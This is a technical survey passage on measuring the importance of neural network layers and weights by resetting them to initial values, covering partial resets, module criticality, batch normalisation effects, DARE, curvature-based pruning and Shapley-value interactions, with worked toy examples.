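ResNet-50 doesn't fit this explanation. It does worse with frozen random blocks than without them on both tasks, by about 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet. Random blocks can apparently also hurt performance, and it isn't obvious why they would in the shallowest of the three networks, which has the fewest of them. On CIFAR-10, the deeper networks do almost equally well with or without random blocks, so the blocks seem to help only when the task is hard enough to need them.

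### The same function with different scores

The reset score can differ between two networks that give the same output for every input. This happens even in a network with two parameters:

y = b · relu(a · x)

Relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Both parameters start at 1, and the network learns to output 4 when x = 1. The loss is the squared error, (y − 4)², so it is 9 before training.

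The settings a = 2, b = 2 and a = 4, b = 1 both solve the task. They also compute the same function, since both give 4x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Their reset scores are very different:

| Trained values | Output with a reset | Score of a | Output with b reset | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| a = 4, b = 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The parameters a and b look equally important when both are 2, but only a looks important when a is 4 and b is 1, because b is then back at its initial value.

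Ordinary gradient descent leads to the even split here because the two parameters start out equal and always receive equal adjustments, so both reach 2. Training only a would bring it to 4 and leave the other parameter at 1. A reset score therefore depends on how the optimiser distributed the changes between the parameters, as well as on what the finished network does.

Larger ReLU networks have the same freedom. One can multiply all the weights and the bias going into a unit by any positive number and divide the weights coming out of it by the same number without changing the network's outputs. The scores also depend on the initial values. If training had started from a = 2, b = 0.5, which also computes y = x for positive x, and ended at a = 4, b = 1, both scores would be 4. The network in the second row of the table has the same trained parameters and the same starting function, but its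 scores are 9 and 0.

Zeroing avoids this problem because setting either parameter to zero makes the output 0 and the loss 16, whichever of the two solutions the network has found. But a and b always get the same score, so it can't be used to tell which of them changed to solve the task.

### Outputs of the wrong size

In the solution with a = 4 and b = 1, resetting a lowers the output from 4 to 1. The output still has the right sign and responds to the right input, but it is too small. A whole layer can fail in the same way. If training made its weights much larger, resetting them makes its outputs much smaller than those the later layers were trained on.

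In a classifier, smaller outputs alone can produce a high importance score. Suppose the output for the correct class, before conversion into a probability, is 5 higher than the outputs for nine other classes, which are all equal. The correct class then has a probability of about 0.94, and the loss is 0.06. If a reset halves all the outputs, the lead shrinks to 2.5, the probability falls to about 0.58 and the loss rises to 0.55. The resulting importance score of 0.49 looks substantial, but doubling the outputs would bring it back to zero.

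*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (Yu and Guth, 2026) shows that size alone can account for everything a layer seems to have learned. Yu and Guth trained a small convolutional network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 pictures, then fine-tuned it on a different set of random labels. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch of pretraining saved roughly one epoch of fine-tuning. To find out which weights were responsible, they kept the trained values of one type of weight, reset the rest, and fine-tuned the network. Because the network was trained further after the reset, the result is a saving in training time, not a reset score.

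The last layer and the convolutional weights each preserved much of the benefit on their own, while the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation preserved little. But after 45 epochs, the norm of the last layer had grown to 23.7 times its initial value, and that of the convolutional weights to only 1.14 times.

Yu and Guth then repeated the experiment with the kept weights scaled back to their initial norm. The last layer's benefit vanished, so it had come only from the size of the weights. With a fixed learning rate, large weights in that layer cause larger updates, which speed up fine-tuning. The benefit of the convolutional weights hardly changed, so it must come from their pattern. When pretraining used images of random pixels, rescaling weakened the convolutional benefit without removing it, which suggests that the weights' size played some part in that case. All these conclusions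 held when Yu and Guth gave the other layers freshly drawn weights instead of their initial ones.

A similar control would improve many reset experiments. After resetting a layer, one can multiply its weights by a single number to match the trained layer's norm, then measure the loss again. If most of the damage disappears, the network mainly needed larger outputs from that layer, but if the damage remains, the layer's pattern of weights matters. The toy network shows the limit of this control, because rescaling a single reset parameter to its trained size restores the trained value exactly. In a layer with thousands of weights, matching the norm reveals much less about the trained weights.

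Outputs can also have the right size but the wrong arrangement, as when a feature that the next layer normally receives from one unit is spread across several others. In a further experiment, Yu and Guth kept only the covariance of the convolutional weights, which describes which combinations of inputs a layer responds to most strongly, but not which units respond to them. To correct for differences in arrangement, they found the rotation or reflection that best matched each modified layer's outputs to the originals and applied it to the next layer's weights. Some of the benefit survived with this alignment, which was important for preserving it. A layer can thus retain useful information and still score badly because its outputs are arranged differently from those the next layer was trained on. The evidence comes from one seven-layer network memorising random data, so it is not yet clear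 how much this effect matters in larger models.

### Batch normalisation and its stored statistics

Batch normalisation, which is meant to control the size of a layer's outputs, can make a reset harder to interpret. It subtracts a mean from the outputs, divides the result by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of examples during training, but usually from running averages stored in the network during evaluation.

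After a reset, these averages are out of date. Suppose that the trained convolution produced outputs with a standard deviation of 4, and that its initial version produces outputs with a standard deviation of 1. The normalisation still divides by 4, so the next layer receives signals a quarter of the usual size. The experimenter has three options:

- keep the stored averages from the trained network
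- restore the ones from the initial checkpoint along with the layer's weights
- run some data through the reset network and compute new averages

Computing new averages removes the mismatch in size and needs no gradients. However, it lets the rest of the network adjust to the reset, so it measures something slightly different from the plain score. Experimenters should specify which option they chose when they define the group S, because the averages are stored in the checkpoint but gradient descent doesn't train them.

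This could affect the comparison of fifty ResNet-50 models, in which Gavrikov and colleagues left the normalisation layers unchanged. If they also kept the running averages, those averages described the outputs of the trained convolution, not those of its random replacement. Some layers may then have looked critical mainly because their outputs had the wrong scale. Most transformers avoid this problem because they compute the statistics afresh for every input instead of using stored averages.

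In ResNet-50 models with batch normalisation, Zhang and colleagues found that, for many layers, going back to the values after the first epoch did more harm than going back to the initial values, even though the first-epoch values already contain some training. They suggest that aggressive early learning greatly changes the weights or the normalisation statistics, and that later training brings the layers back into balance. In support of this, some layers on CIFAR-10 were farther from their initial values after one epoch than at the end of training, though the connection was less clear on ImageNet.

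Rewinding scores don't necessarily fall steadily towards zero as the checkpoint gets later. A peak at an early checkpoint may come from a temporary disruption in training, so it doesn't show that the layer learned something useful and then unlearned it. Partial resets avoid this problem because they use only the initial and trained values, moving the layer part of the way back along a straight line between them.

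### Zero compared with the initial value

The effect of replacing weights with zero depends heavily on the architecture. If every weight in one layer of a plain fully connected network is zero, the network gives the same output for every picture, because the later layers always receive the same input. With ten equally common classes, the loss is then at least 2.30. Zeroing any layer ruins the network in this way, so the results hardly help to rank the layers. In a ResNet, zeroing a block's weights mostly removes the block, because the shortcut still carries the signal. Choosing a replacement is no easier for activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists averages, values from other inputs and optimised constants as alternatives to zero.

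The better replacement for an individual weight depends on the direction in which training was moving it. Zhou and colleagues investigated this with the lottery-ticket procedure, which finds small networks that train well. The procedure trains a network, permanently sets the weights with the smallest trained values to zero, returns the others to their initial values and trains those again. When the researchers held the pruned weights at their initial values instead of zero, the networks performed significantly worse, except perhaps at high levels of pruning, where so many zeros leave the network with too few working connections.

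Their explanation is that the procedure tends to prune weights that were already heading towards zero. If a weight falls from 0.05 to 0.01 during training, setting it to zero changes its trained value by 0.01, while resetting it changes it by 0.04. For a weight that grows from 0.01 to 0.03, resetting is the smaller change, at 0.02 rather than 0.03.

To test this, they set a pruned weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise held it at its initial value. This matched the original procedure at low levels of pruning and beat it at high levels. One control zeroed the same number of pruned weights at random, and a second zeroed those that had moved away from zero. Both did significantly worse, and the second also did worse than holding all the pruned weights at their initial values. The networks were small and were retrained after every change, so these results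 aren't reset scores. But the controls are good evidence that a replacement does less harm when it is close to the value training would have reached.

The way an experimenter selects a group of weights can favour one replacement over another. Zeroing will look as if it has little effect if the weights have small trained values, and so will resetting if the weights hardly moved during training.

Fine-tuned language models perform much better when weights are reset to their pretrained values than when they are set to zero, because the pretrained values provide most of the model's abilities. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduces a method called DARE, which resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values and scales up the updates to the others. Resetting 90% of the weights this way usually had little effect on performance, but setting just 10% to zero severely reduced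 it. WizardMath-13B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, went from solving 64.22% of the school math problems in the GSM8K test to solving 0.38%.

A plain reset of 90% of the weights can do much more harm than DARE, although both remove the same updates, because DARE also scales up the updates that remain. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a random fraction p of the weights lose their updates, on average only a fraction 1 − p of the change that fine-tuning made to the output remains. DARE restores the average by multiplying the remaining updates by 1/(1 − p), which is ten when p = 0.9. With this correction, the internal signals of WizardMath-7B had a cosine similarity to the original above 0.95 (1 would mean the same direction). Without it, the similarity dropped to about 0.68.

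If a model was trained in several stages, a reset score is meaningful only when reported with the checkpoint that supplied the initial values. WizardCoder-Python-13B, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further training on 500 billion tokens of mostly code-related data. Most of its weights differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Using DARE to reset just 10% of the weights to their Llama 2 values reduced the share of HumanEval programming problems the model solved from 63.41% to zero, even with the correction for size.

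### Resetting the weights that moved most

In *Experiments with Rich Regime Training for Deep Learning*, Li and Banerjee (2021) trained fully connected networks on 10,000 MNIST images. The networks had either one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 units or four hidden layers of up to 5,000 units each. Li and Banerjee then ranked all the weights by the absolute difference between their trained and initial values, and called those at the top "active" and those at the bottom "lazy".

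Resetting only the most active 0.1% of weights lowered test accuracy at every width. For most networks, accuracy was lowest when about 10% were reset. Beyond that it rose again, particularly in wide networks. Resetting more weights can therefore do less harm, so the score doesn't simply measure how much learning the reset removed. When only the active weights are reset, the lazy ones keep small adjustments that suited the active weights' trained values. Resetting the lazy weights too removes this mismatch.

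At the far end of the curve, where every weight has its initial value, the network has learned nothing about the labels, so its average accuracy over many random starts should be about 10% at any width. Li and Banerjee nevertheless report higher accuracy for wider untrained networks. They repeated each experiment five times, so some of the recovery may come from the particular starts they drew.

In a network with a single hidden layer of 100,000 units, keeping the trained values of about 10% of the weights was enough to match the fully trained network. This supports the paper's claim that a small set of active weights accounts for most of what these networks learned. The evidence would be more convincing with a matched control that resets a random 0.1% of the weights.

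These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found no obvious relation between how far a layer of an MNIST network had moved and how much resetting it harmed the network. But Zhang and colleagues compared whole layers, using either a typical movement or the largest single movement in each, while Li and Banerjee selected the extreme weights from the entire network. A layer can contain many of those weights even if its average movement is modest.

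Li and Banerjee also looked at where the active weights were, this time counting a weight as active if it had one of the largest gradients in an epoch. These weights were spread over all the layers in narrow networks, but in wide fully connected networks they were concentrated in the first and last layers, with hardly any in between. The first and last layers were also the ones that reduced accuracy the most when reset in the networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues.

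## Partial resets and the module criticality measure

A partial reset moves a group of parameters only some of the way back to its initial values, along a straight line:

partly reset values = (1 − α) · initial values + α · trained values

All other parameters keep their trained values, as in a full reset. At α = 1 the network is unchanged from training, at α = 0 the group is fully reset, and at α = 0.7 every parameter in the group has lost 30% of its update. Measuring the loss at ten or twenty values of α gives a curve, and the reset score is the difference between the losses at α = 0 and α = 1.

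### What the curve adds to the end point

Suppose resetting either of two layers raises the loss by 0.45. As α falls, the loss might rise steadily for one layer, but stay flat for the other until 90% of the update is gone and then jump. Both layers have the same reset score, even though the second needs only a small part of its update.

Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, found a case like this in translation models. They scored each component by the smallest α that kept the model within half a point of the trained model's BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. They also measured the harm from setting the component's output to zero. The two measures mostly agreed, but they differed for the lowest feed-forward layers of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation. Zeroing these layers' outputs did a lot of harm, yet their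 α scores were low. Performance was bad at the initial values and recovered dramatically at a small α, apparently about 0.3 (the paper prints 3). A full reset would therefore have made these layers look critical, although they could lose roughly 70% of their update with little harm.

*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) proves that in a deep network without activation functions, the squared loss is convex in α when only one layer changes. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between its ends, so removing half the update raises the loss by at most half the reset score. The same bound holds for the output layer of any classifier with cross-entropy loss, because the class scores are linear in that layer's weights and cross-entropy is convex in the scores. Inner layers of ordinary networks have no such guarantee.

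When Chatterji and colleagues moved a critical layer, a non-critical layer or the whole of a ResNet-18 towards its initial values, loss and error rose steadily. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found more varied curves for the blocks of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Some had a barrier, where the loss rose on the way from the initial to the trained values, so a partly reset block can do more harm than a fully reset one. Batch normalisation probably explains much of the difference. Chatterji and colleagues left it out of their ResNets, and Vlaar and Frankle found that it encourages barriers and that its stored means and variances strongly affect a block's curve.

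### What a straight line cannot reveal

Researchers first drew these curves for whole networks. As Vlaar and Frankle recount, Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2015 that the loss of MNIST networks fell steadily as the parameters moved from their initial to their trained values, and concluded that such tasks are relatively easy to optimise. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) later identified several training choices that break this pattern.

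Vlaar and Frankle tested whether the shape of the curve says anything about how good the trained network is. They changed one part of the training at a time and compared the curve with test accuracy:

| Change to training | Curve from initial to trained values | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on ImageNet | Steady fall | Better |
| Less training data | Steady fall, or lower barriers for blocks | Worse |
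| Much stronger weight decay | Plateau, then a sudden drop | Worse |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.01 | No steady fall | Better |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.1 or 0.001 | Steady fall | Worse |
| Deeper network | Higher barriers for blocks | Better |

The shape of the curve doesn't reliably indicate accuracy or how far the weights moved. A steady fall accompanies both better and worse accuracy. The highest learning rate should move the weights furthest, yet its curve fell steadily while the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 did not. Curves for single blocks were more informative than those for whole networks. For example, turning off data augmentation lowered the barriers of individual blocks, but the whole-network curve reflected this change less well.

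Vlaar and Frankle also reset one block of a trained network and then trained the whole network further. It generally ended up less accurate than a network trained from scratch, so further training doesn't necessarily repair a reset.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, traced the plateaus to the biases of the last layer. If the initial weights are small, moving all r layers to α multiplies the signal passing through them by about α^r, but those biases only by α. Halfway along the line in a ten-layer network, the signal has about 0.1% of its trained strength and the biases have 50%. The network then assigns every picture to the class with the largest bias, so accuracy stays at chance. When they removed the biases, or shrank them at the same rate as the signal, the plateau in the error became much shorter. They also constructed a function that is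 extremely hard to minimise but has a smooth, falling curve, and an easy one whose curve goes up and down.

Moving a single layer avoids this compounding. In a plain ReLU network with no biases and tiny initial weights, moving one layer multiplies all the class scores by about α, so accuracy barely changes along most of the line even though the loss rises.

### The definition of module criticality

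A layer may tolerate the exact weights on the line but fail if they are slightly off. Chatterji and colleagues therefore added random noise to the partly reset weights and combined the two tests in one number. They applied it to modules, which in their experiments are single convolutional or fully connected layers:

criticality = the smallest α² · ‖update‖² / σ² for which the average training error is at most ε

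- α is the fraction of the update that remains, from 0 to 1.
- ‖update‖² is the sum of the squared changes that training made to the module's weights.
- σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each weight, and can be at most 1.
- ε is the highest acceptable training error, which was 0.1 in the main comparisons. The error is the fraction of training pictures the network misclassifies, averaged over draws of the noise.

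The search covers all allowed pairs of α and σ, while the other modules keep their trained values. The criticality of the network is the sum of the criticalities of its modules.

Chatterji and colleagues picture the loss as a valley that connects the trained weights to the initial ones. A ball rolls through it from the trained end, and the ball's radius represents the noise. A non-critical module has a wide valley that lets a large ball get close to the initial weights. In a critical module, the valley narrows or its floor rises before the ball gets there. The formula for criticality uses the distance still left to the initial weights, α · ‖update‖, so a ball that gets further gives a lower criticality. Their caption instead describes criticality as how far the ball can go, divided by its radius.

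For example, suppose that a module's update has a squared norm of 100, and that the experimenter finds the largest noise the network tolerates at four values of α:

| α | Largest σ with training error at most 0.1 | α² · 100 / σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 40,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 22,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 0 | None | – |

Of these options, α = 0.6 gives the lowest value, so the criticality is 22,500. Going from α = 1 to 0.6 reduces α² to 36% of its value but σ² only to 64%. Going from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the ratio because the valley's width shrinks by a larger factor than α does.

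If the network had tolerated even slight noise at α = 0, the criticality would have been zero. Every module that passes a full reset in this sense therefore adds nothing to the sum, however wide or narrow its valley.

One weakness is that σ is absolute. Noise of 0.04 overwhelms weights of about 0.01 but hardly affects weights of about 1, so rescaling two layers without changing the network's outputs can change their criticality. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) made the noise proportional to the norm of the weights instead. As well as a straight line back to the initial values, they tried a path through the saved checkpoints. Both routes were informative for image classifiers, and the valleys became tighter towards the output, which fits the idea that later layers are more specialised for the new task. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial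 Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) keeps the scaling but drops the path to the initial values, and measures how much the worst small change to a module's weights reduces resistance to adversarial images.

### Where the formula comes from

The ratio comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of a network with randomly perturbed weights. The argument uses two probability distributions over the weights. The prior must not depend on the training data, so Chatterji and colleagues centre it on the random initial values. The posterior may depend on the data, and they centre it on the partly reset weights, with noise of size σ. For m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

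average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. If the prior has a suitable spread, a module with k weights contributes about

½ · k · log(1 + α² · ‖update‖² / (kσ²))

Since log(1 + x) is never more than x, this is at most ½ · α² · ‖update‖² / σ², which is half the ratio in the definition. Moving towards the initial values makes the KL term smaller but tends to raise the training error. Criticality is the smallest ratio that keeps this error within ε. The prior's spread can't be fitted to the data either, so the proof uses a list of possible spreads fixed in advance and adds a small penalty for choosing among them.

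There are two gaps between this theorem and the measure. The theorem applies to a noisy, partly reset network, and Chatterji and colleagues conjecture that the trained network does at least as well on new data. The theorem also applies to moving all the modules at once, whereas the measure tests them one at a time, and a network that tolerates each change separately may not tolerate them all together.

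The bound is also too loose to use as a guarantee. Chatterji and colleagues compared nine architectures on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, and the lowest network criticality was 170,000. For that value, the bound on the error is 0.1 + √(42,500 / 50,000), or about 102%. The measure is therefore useful only if it ranks networks correctly.

### Simpler measures that failed

Chatterji and colleagues first checked whether something easier to compute would identify critical modules. The singular values of the weight matrices looked similar for critical and non-critical modules. The distance each module had moved didn't separate them either, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found earlier. The formula for criticality combines this distance with α and σ, so α and σ must account for much of the difference between modules.

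They also used a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment to compare the network's activations before and after a module was reset. The activations stayed similar when the module was non-critical, and similarity declined gradually when it was critical. This comparison doesn't avoid the work of a reset, since the reset has to be performed first.

### Ranking architectures

The main test was whether lower network criticality goes with a lower generalisation error, meaning test error minus training error. The table gives criticality in units of 100,000:

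| Network | CIFAR-10 error gap (%) | CIFAR-10 criticality | CIFAR-100 error gap (%) | CIFAR-100 criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.61 | 2.2 | 30.6 | 16 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 29.3 | 14 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 31.1 | 19 |
| ResNet-101 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 25.5 | 13 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.8 | 4.1 | 35.3 | 26 |
| VGG-11 | 8.51 | 2.8 | 43.5 | 2.4 |
| VGG-16 | 7.47 | 2.7 | 32.69 | 46 |
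| Fully connected, smaller | 29.83 | 57 | 57.59 | 120 |
| Fully connected, larger | 26.45 | 62 | 53.17 | 230 |

Chatterji and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Criticality scored 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The next best measure on CIFAR-10 was a PAC-Bayes measure without the partial reset, which scored 0.42. On CIFAR-100 it was distance from the initial values, which scored 0.33.

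Much of this success comes from the two fully connected networks, which generalise far worse than the others and have far higher criticality. Without them, τ falls to 0.33 on both datasets, and a random ranking of the remaining seven networks would do at least as well about one time in five. The measure does particularly badly on VGG-11, which has the lowest criticality on CIFAR-100 but the largest error gap of the seven convolutional networks.

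The measure did better at detecting bad training data. A ResNet-18 trained on correct labels had lower criticality than one trained with 20% of the labels corrupted, and generalisation error was 4.62% for the first and 35% for the second. But on CIFAR-10 the measure ranked four ResNet-18s of different widths in exactly the wrong order (τ = −1). The widest network generalised best, with a gap of 2.88%, yet had the highest criticality. All the other measures compared failed in the same way. Wider networks have more weights, so the sum of their squared updates tends to be larger, and this may outweigh any benefit of the extra width.

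### Later evidence on generalisation

Good average rankings can hide such failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluates measures on their worst cases as well as their averages, and finds that many fail in most settings. When only depth varied on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that some measures change greatly after adjustments to training that barely affect test error. With a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing, changing the optimiser reduced one measure, the path norm, from about 100,000 to about 0.1. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was more stable, but it was nearly identical for MNIST, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, even though test errors differed clearly. Criticality also depends on the trained weights and comes from a PAC-Bayes bound, so a convincing test of it should vary the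 optimiser and the dataset as well as the architecture.

Gavrikov and colleagues compared fifty ResNet-50 models trained with different methods. Across all fifty, Spearman's rank correlation between average criticality and ImageNet accuracy was −0.46, so models with higher criticality tended to be less accurate. Without the adversarially trained models, about 35 remained and the correlation was only −0.17. A correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. They consider a causal link unlikely.

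This is weak evidence about the original measure, because Gavrikov and colleagues measure criticality by full re-randomisation, without partial resets, added noise or division by σ². They also compare accuracy rather than the gap between training and test error.

They also reverse the earlier result, writing that Chatterji and colleagues found that more complex networks seem to generalise better, and they suggest on this basis that higher criticality may go with better networks. Chatterji and colleagues claimed that networks with lower criticality generalise better, so the correlation of −0.46 is in the direction they predicted, though most of it depends on the adversarially trained models.

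## Why the scores of separate groups do not add up

Chatterji and colleagues calculate a network's criticality by adding up the criticalities of its modules, each tested while the others keep their trained values. It is tempting to add up reset scores in the same way. But the sum equals the harm from resetting everything together only if the effects of the groups are independent, and in real networks they usually aren't. The interaction of two groups A and B is the size of the discrepancy:

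interaction(A, B) = score(A and B together) − score(A) − score(B)

If the interaction is positive, resetting both groups does more harm than their separate scores suggest. If it is negative, it does less.

### The interaction near a minimum

For small changes, calculus gives a formula for the interaction. It uses the gradient g, which contains the slope of the loss for each parameter, and the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. The entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. Write d for the update of a group, with zeros for all parameters outside it. A reset subtracts d from the trained values, so to second order

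score ≈ −gᵀd + ½ · dᵀHd

At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, which leaves ½ · dᵀHd. Resetting A and B together subtracts d_A + d_B, and multiplying out gives

score(A and B together) ≈ ½ · d_AᵀHd_A + ½ · d_BᵀHd_B + d_AᵀHd_B

The first two terms are the separate scores, so the third is the interaction. It is the sum of dᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · dⱼ over all pairs of a parameter i in A and a parameter j in B.

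For example, suppose a model's output is a + b, the target is 2, and the loss is the squared error. Both parameters start at 0 and end at 1, where the loss is 0. Resetting either one lowers the output to 1 and raises the loss to 1, but resetting both lowers the output to 0 and raises the loss to 4. Every entry of H is 2, so the formula gives an interaction of 1 · 2 · 1 = 2, which is the difference between 4 and the sum of the separate scores, 1 + 1.

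Updates in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model outputs a + b, both parameters start at 0, and the loss is the squared error. If the target is 1 and the trained values are a = 2 and b = −1, resetting a raises the loss by 4 and resetting b raises it by 1, but resetting both raises it by only 1. The difference between the joint increase and the sum of the separate ones is the interaction term, 2ab = 2 · 2 · (−1) = −4.

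A network with 50 layers has 1,225 pairs of layers, so even interactions that are individually small can outweigh the separate scores.

### Pruning by curvature

Researchers who prune networks have used this expansion since about 1990. *Optimal Brain Damage* estimated the harm from deleting each parameter of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Deletion sets a parameter to zero, so the change is its whole trained value u instead of its update, and the estimate is ½ · Hᵢᵢ · uᵢ². Le Cun, Denker and Solla ignored the off-diagonal entries of H because the full matrix for about 2,600 parameters had 6.5 million entries. This is equivalent to assuming that the effects of separate deletions add up.

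In Le Cun and colleagues' experiment, the sum of the estimates matched the real loss until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that, the loss rose faster than predicted. They attribute this to the neglected cross terms, which matter more as the number of deletions grows, and to the terms beyond second order, which matter more when larger parameters are deleted. Even up to 30%, the test was easy, because they deleted the parameters with the lowest estimates first.

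Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found that H was far from diagonal in every problem they examined, with many off-diagonal entries as large as those on the diagonal. In a network of nine weights that computes XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on), the diagonal approximation picked the wrong weight to delete, and further training couldn't repair the damage. Their own method uses the whole matrix and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. They note that one could also fix a weight at some other constant, which could be its initial value. For a weight with update d, the harm would then be

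d² / (2 · [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

When weight i is reset and the other weights are adjusted to minimize the loss, the estimated increase in loss is never more than ½ · Hᵢᵢ · d², where H is the Hessian of the loss and d is the difference between the weight's trained and initial values. The increase can be smaller because the other weights can compensate. It therefore estimates how replaceable the weight's update is, whereas a reset score keeps the other weights fixed.

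*The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method that chooses all the weights to delete at once. The method includes the cross terms between deleted weights and swaps weights in and out of the set to look for combinations whose effects cancel. At high levels of pruning, this selection beat the other methods tested, which suggests that the interactions are large enough to be worth the extra computation.

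### Why full resets are too large for the formula

The formula assumes that the network is at a minimum and that the change is small. Assuming a small change is often reasonable in pruning, where, as *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) notes, the candidates for deletion tend to be small weights. But a full reset undoes everything training did to a group, so the change can be large. The network also may not be at a minimum on the data used for scoring. Many experimenters use held-out data, where the gradient generally isn't zero even if it is zero on the training data.

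The formula can fail badly for classifiers that are confident and correct. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a lead of 10 before the conversion to probabilities, and a reset cuts the lead to zero. The loss rises from almost nothing to 0.69, but the second-order formula predicts a rise of about 0.003, even with the gradient included. The loss is almost flat at a lead of 10, and its curvature there contains hardly any information about the loss at a lead of zero.

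### Backup and teamwork

Two toy models show how parameters can interact when their values change by a large amount. Each model has a target of 1, a squared loss, and two parameters, a and b, that start at 0 and end at 1. The first model outputs the smaller of 1 and a + b, and the second outputs a · b. Both have a loss of 1 before training and 0 after it.

| Output | Cost of resetting a | Cost of resetting b | Cost of resetting both | Interaction | Interaction by the formula |
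|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| a · b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +2 |

The total gain from training is 1 in both models. In the first, either parameter alone is enough to produce the right output, so both separate scores are zero and an experimenter might conclude that neither update mattered. In the second, neither parameter has any effect without the other, so each separate score equals the whole gain and the two add up to 2.

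The second-order formula gets both interactions wrong. The loss of the first model is constant near the trained values, so the formula predicts that no reset will raise it. For the second model, the formula predicts that resetting both parameters will raise the loss by 4, and it gives the interaction the wrong sign.

These end points are possible but somewhat artificial. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 takes the first model from 0 to 1 in both parameters. With much smaller steps, training would stop when each parameter reached about ½, and resetting either would then raise the loss by ¼. The second model has zero gradient at a = b = 0, so training must start from values slightly above zero.

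### Joining first, joining last and the Shapley value

A group's reset score depends on the order in which the groups receive their trained values. If we start with the untrained network and install the trained values one group at a time, each group's contribution is the drop in loss when its values are installed.

The reset score measures a group's contribution when it joins last, after all the other groups have their trained values. Retention keeps only that group's update, so it measures the group's contribution when it joins first. In the backup model, each parameter contributes 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins last. In the teamwork model, these values are reversed.

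The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, averages a group's contribution over every possible order. Let v(S) be the fall in loss, relative to the untrained network, when only the groups in S have their trained values. With n groups, the Shapley value of group i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

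The sum covers every set S of the other groups, and |S| is the number of groups in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the groups in S join before i. In any single order, the groups' contributions add up to the whole gain from training, so their averages over all orders do too.

Each toy model has two possible orders of its parameters, and each parameter contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other. Each parameter's average is therefore ½, and the values add up to the correct total. But they no longer distinguish the model in which either parameter is enough (backup) from the one in which both are needed (teamwork). Any other method would have the same problem if it gave interchangeable parameters equal shares and made the shares add up to the total, because it would also have to give ½ to each.

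The loss of information is easy to see when groups interact only in pairs. In that case

φ(A) = score(A) + ½ · (sum of A's interactions with the other groups)

which gives 0 + ½ for backup and 1 − ½ for teamwork. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a formula of this form to rank attention heads for pruning, though it is based on the entropy of their attention instead of the loss. Near a minimum, the formula reduces to ½ · d_AᵀHd, where d is the update of the whole network. That is also the group's share of the loss change along a straight line from the initial to the trained values.

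With only pairwise interactions, the Shapley value is the average of the reset score and retention. An experimenter can compute both with two evaluations per group. Retention minus the reset score equals the sum of the group's interactions, so it is positive when backup dominates and negative when teamwork does. Reporting the two numbers separately preserves this difference and takes less computation than reporting the Shapley value, so it is the better choice unless interactions among three or more groups are large.

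If the groups did not interact, the Shapley value of a group would equal the effect of changing that group alone, as *All for 1-Bit* (2026) points out for layer compression.

### Resetting several layers at once

Zhang and colleagues tested whether layers that are robust when reset one at a time are also robust when reset together. They used a fully connected MNIST network with five hidden layers of 256 units, in which only the first layer is critical on its own. When they reset all the layers above the first at once, the network performed badly. As in the backup model, the separate scores are near zero but the joint score is large.

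They then tried smaller groups. Resetting two out of every three layers did somewhat less harm, and resetting every other layer did little harm, so about half of the layers could be reset at once. The results for ResNets on CIFAR-10 were similar. An 18-layer ResNet still performed fairly well after all the blocks except the first in each stage were reset together, but deeper ones did not. For the 50-layer network, restricting the reset to the first and last stages reduced the harm slightly, and resetting every other block reduced it more. About half of the layers in the 152-layer network could also be reset together.

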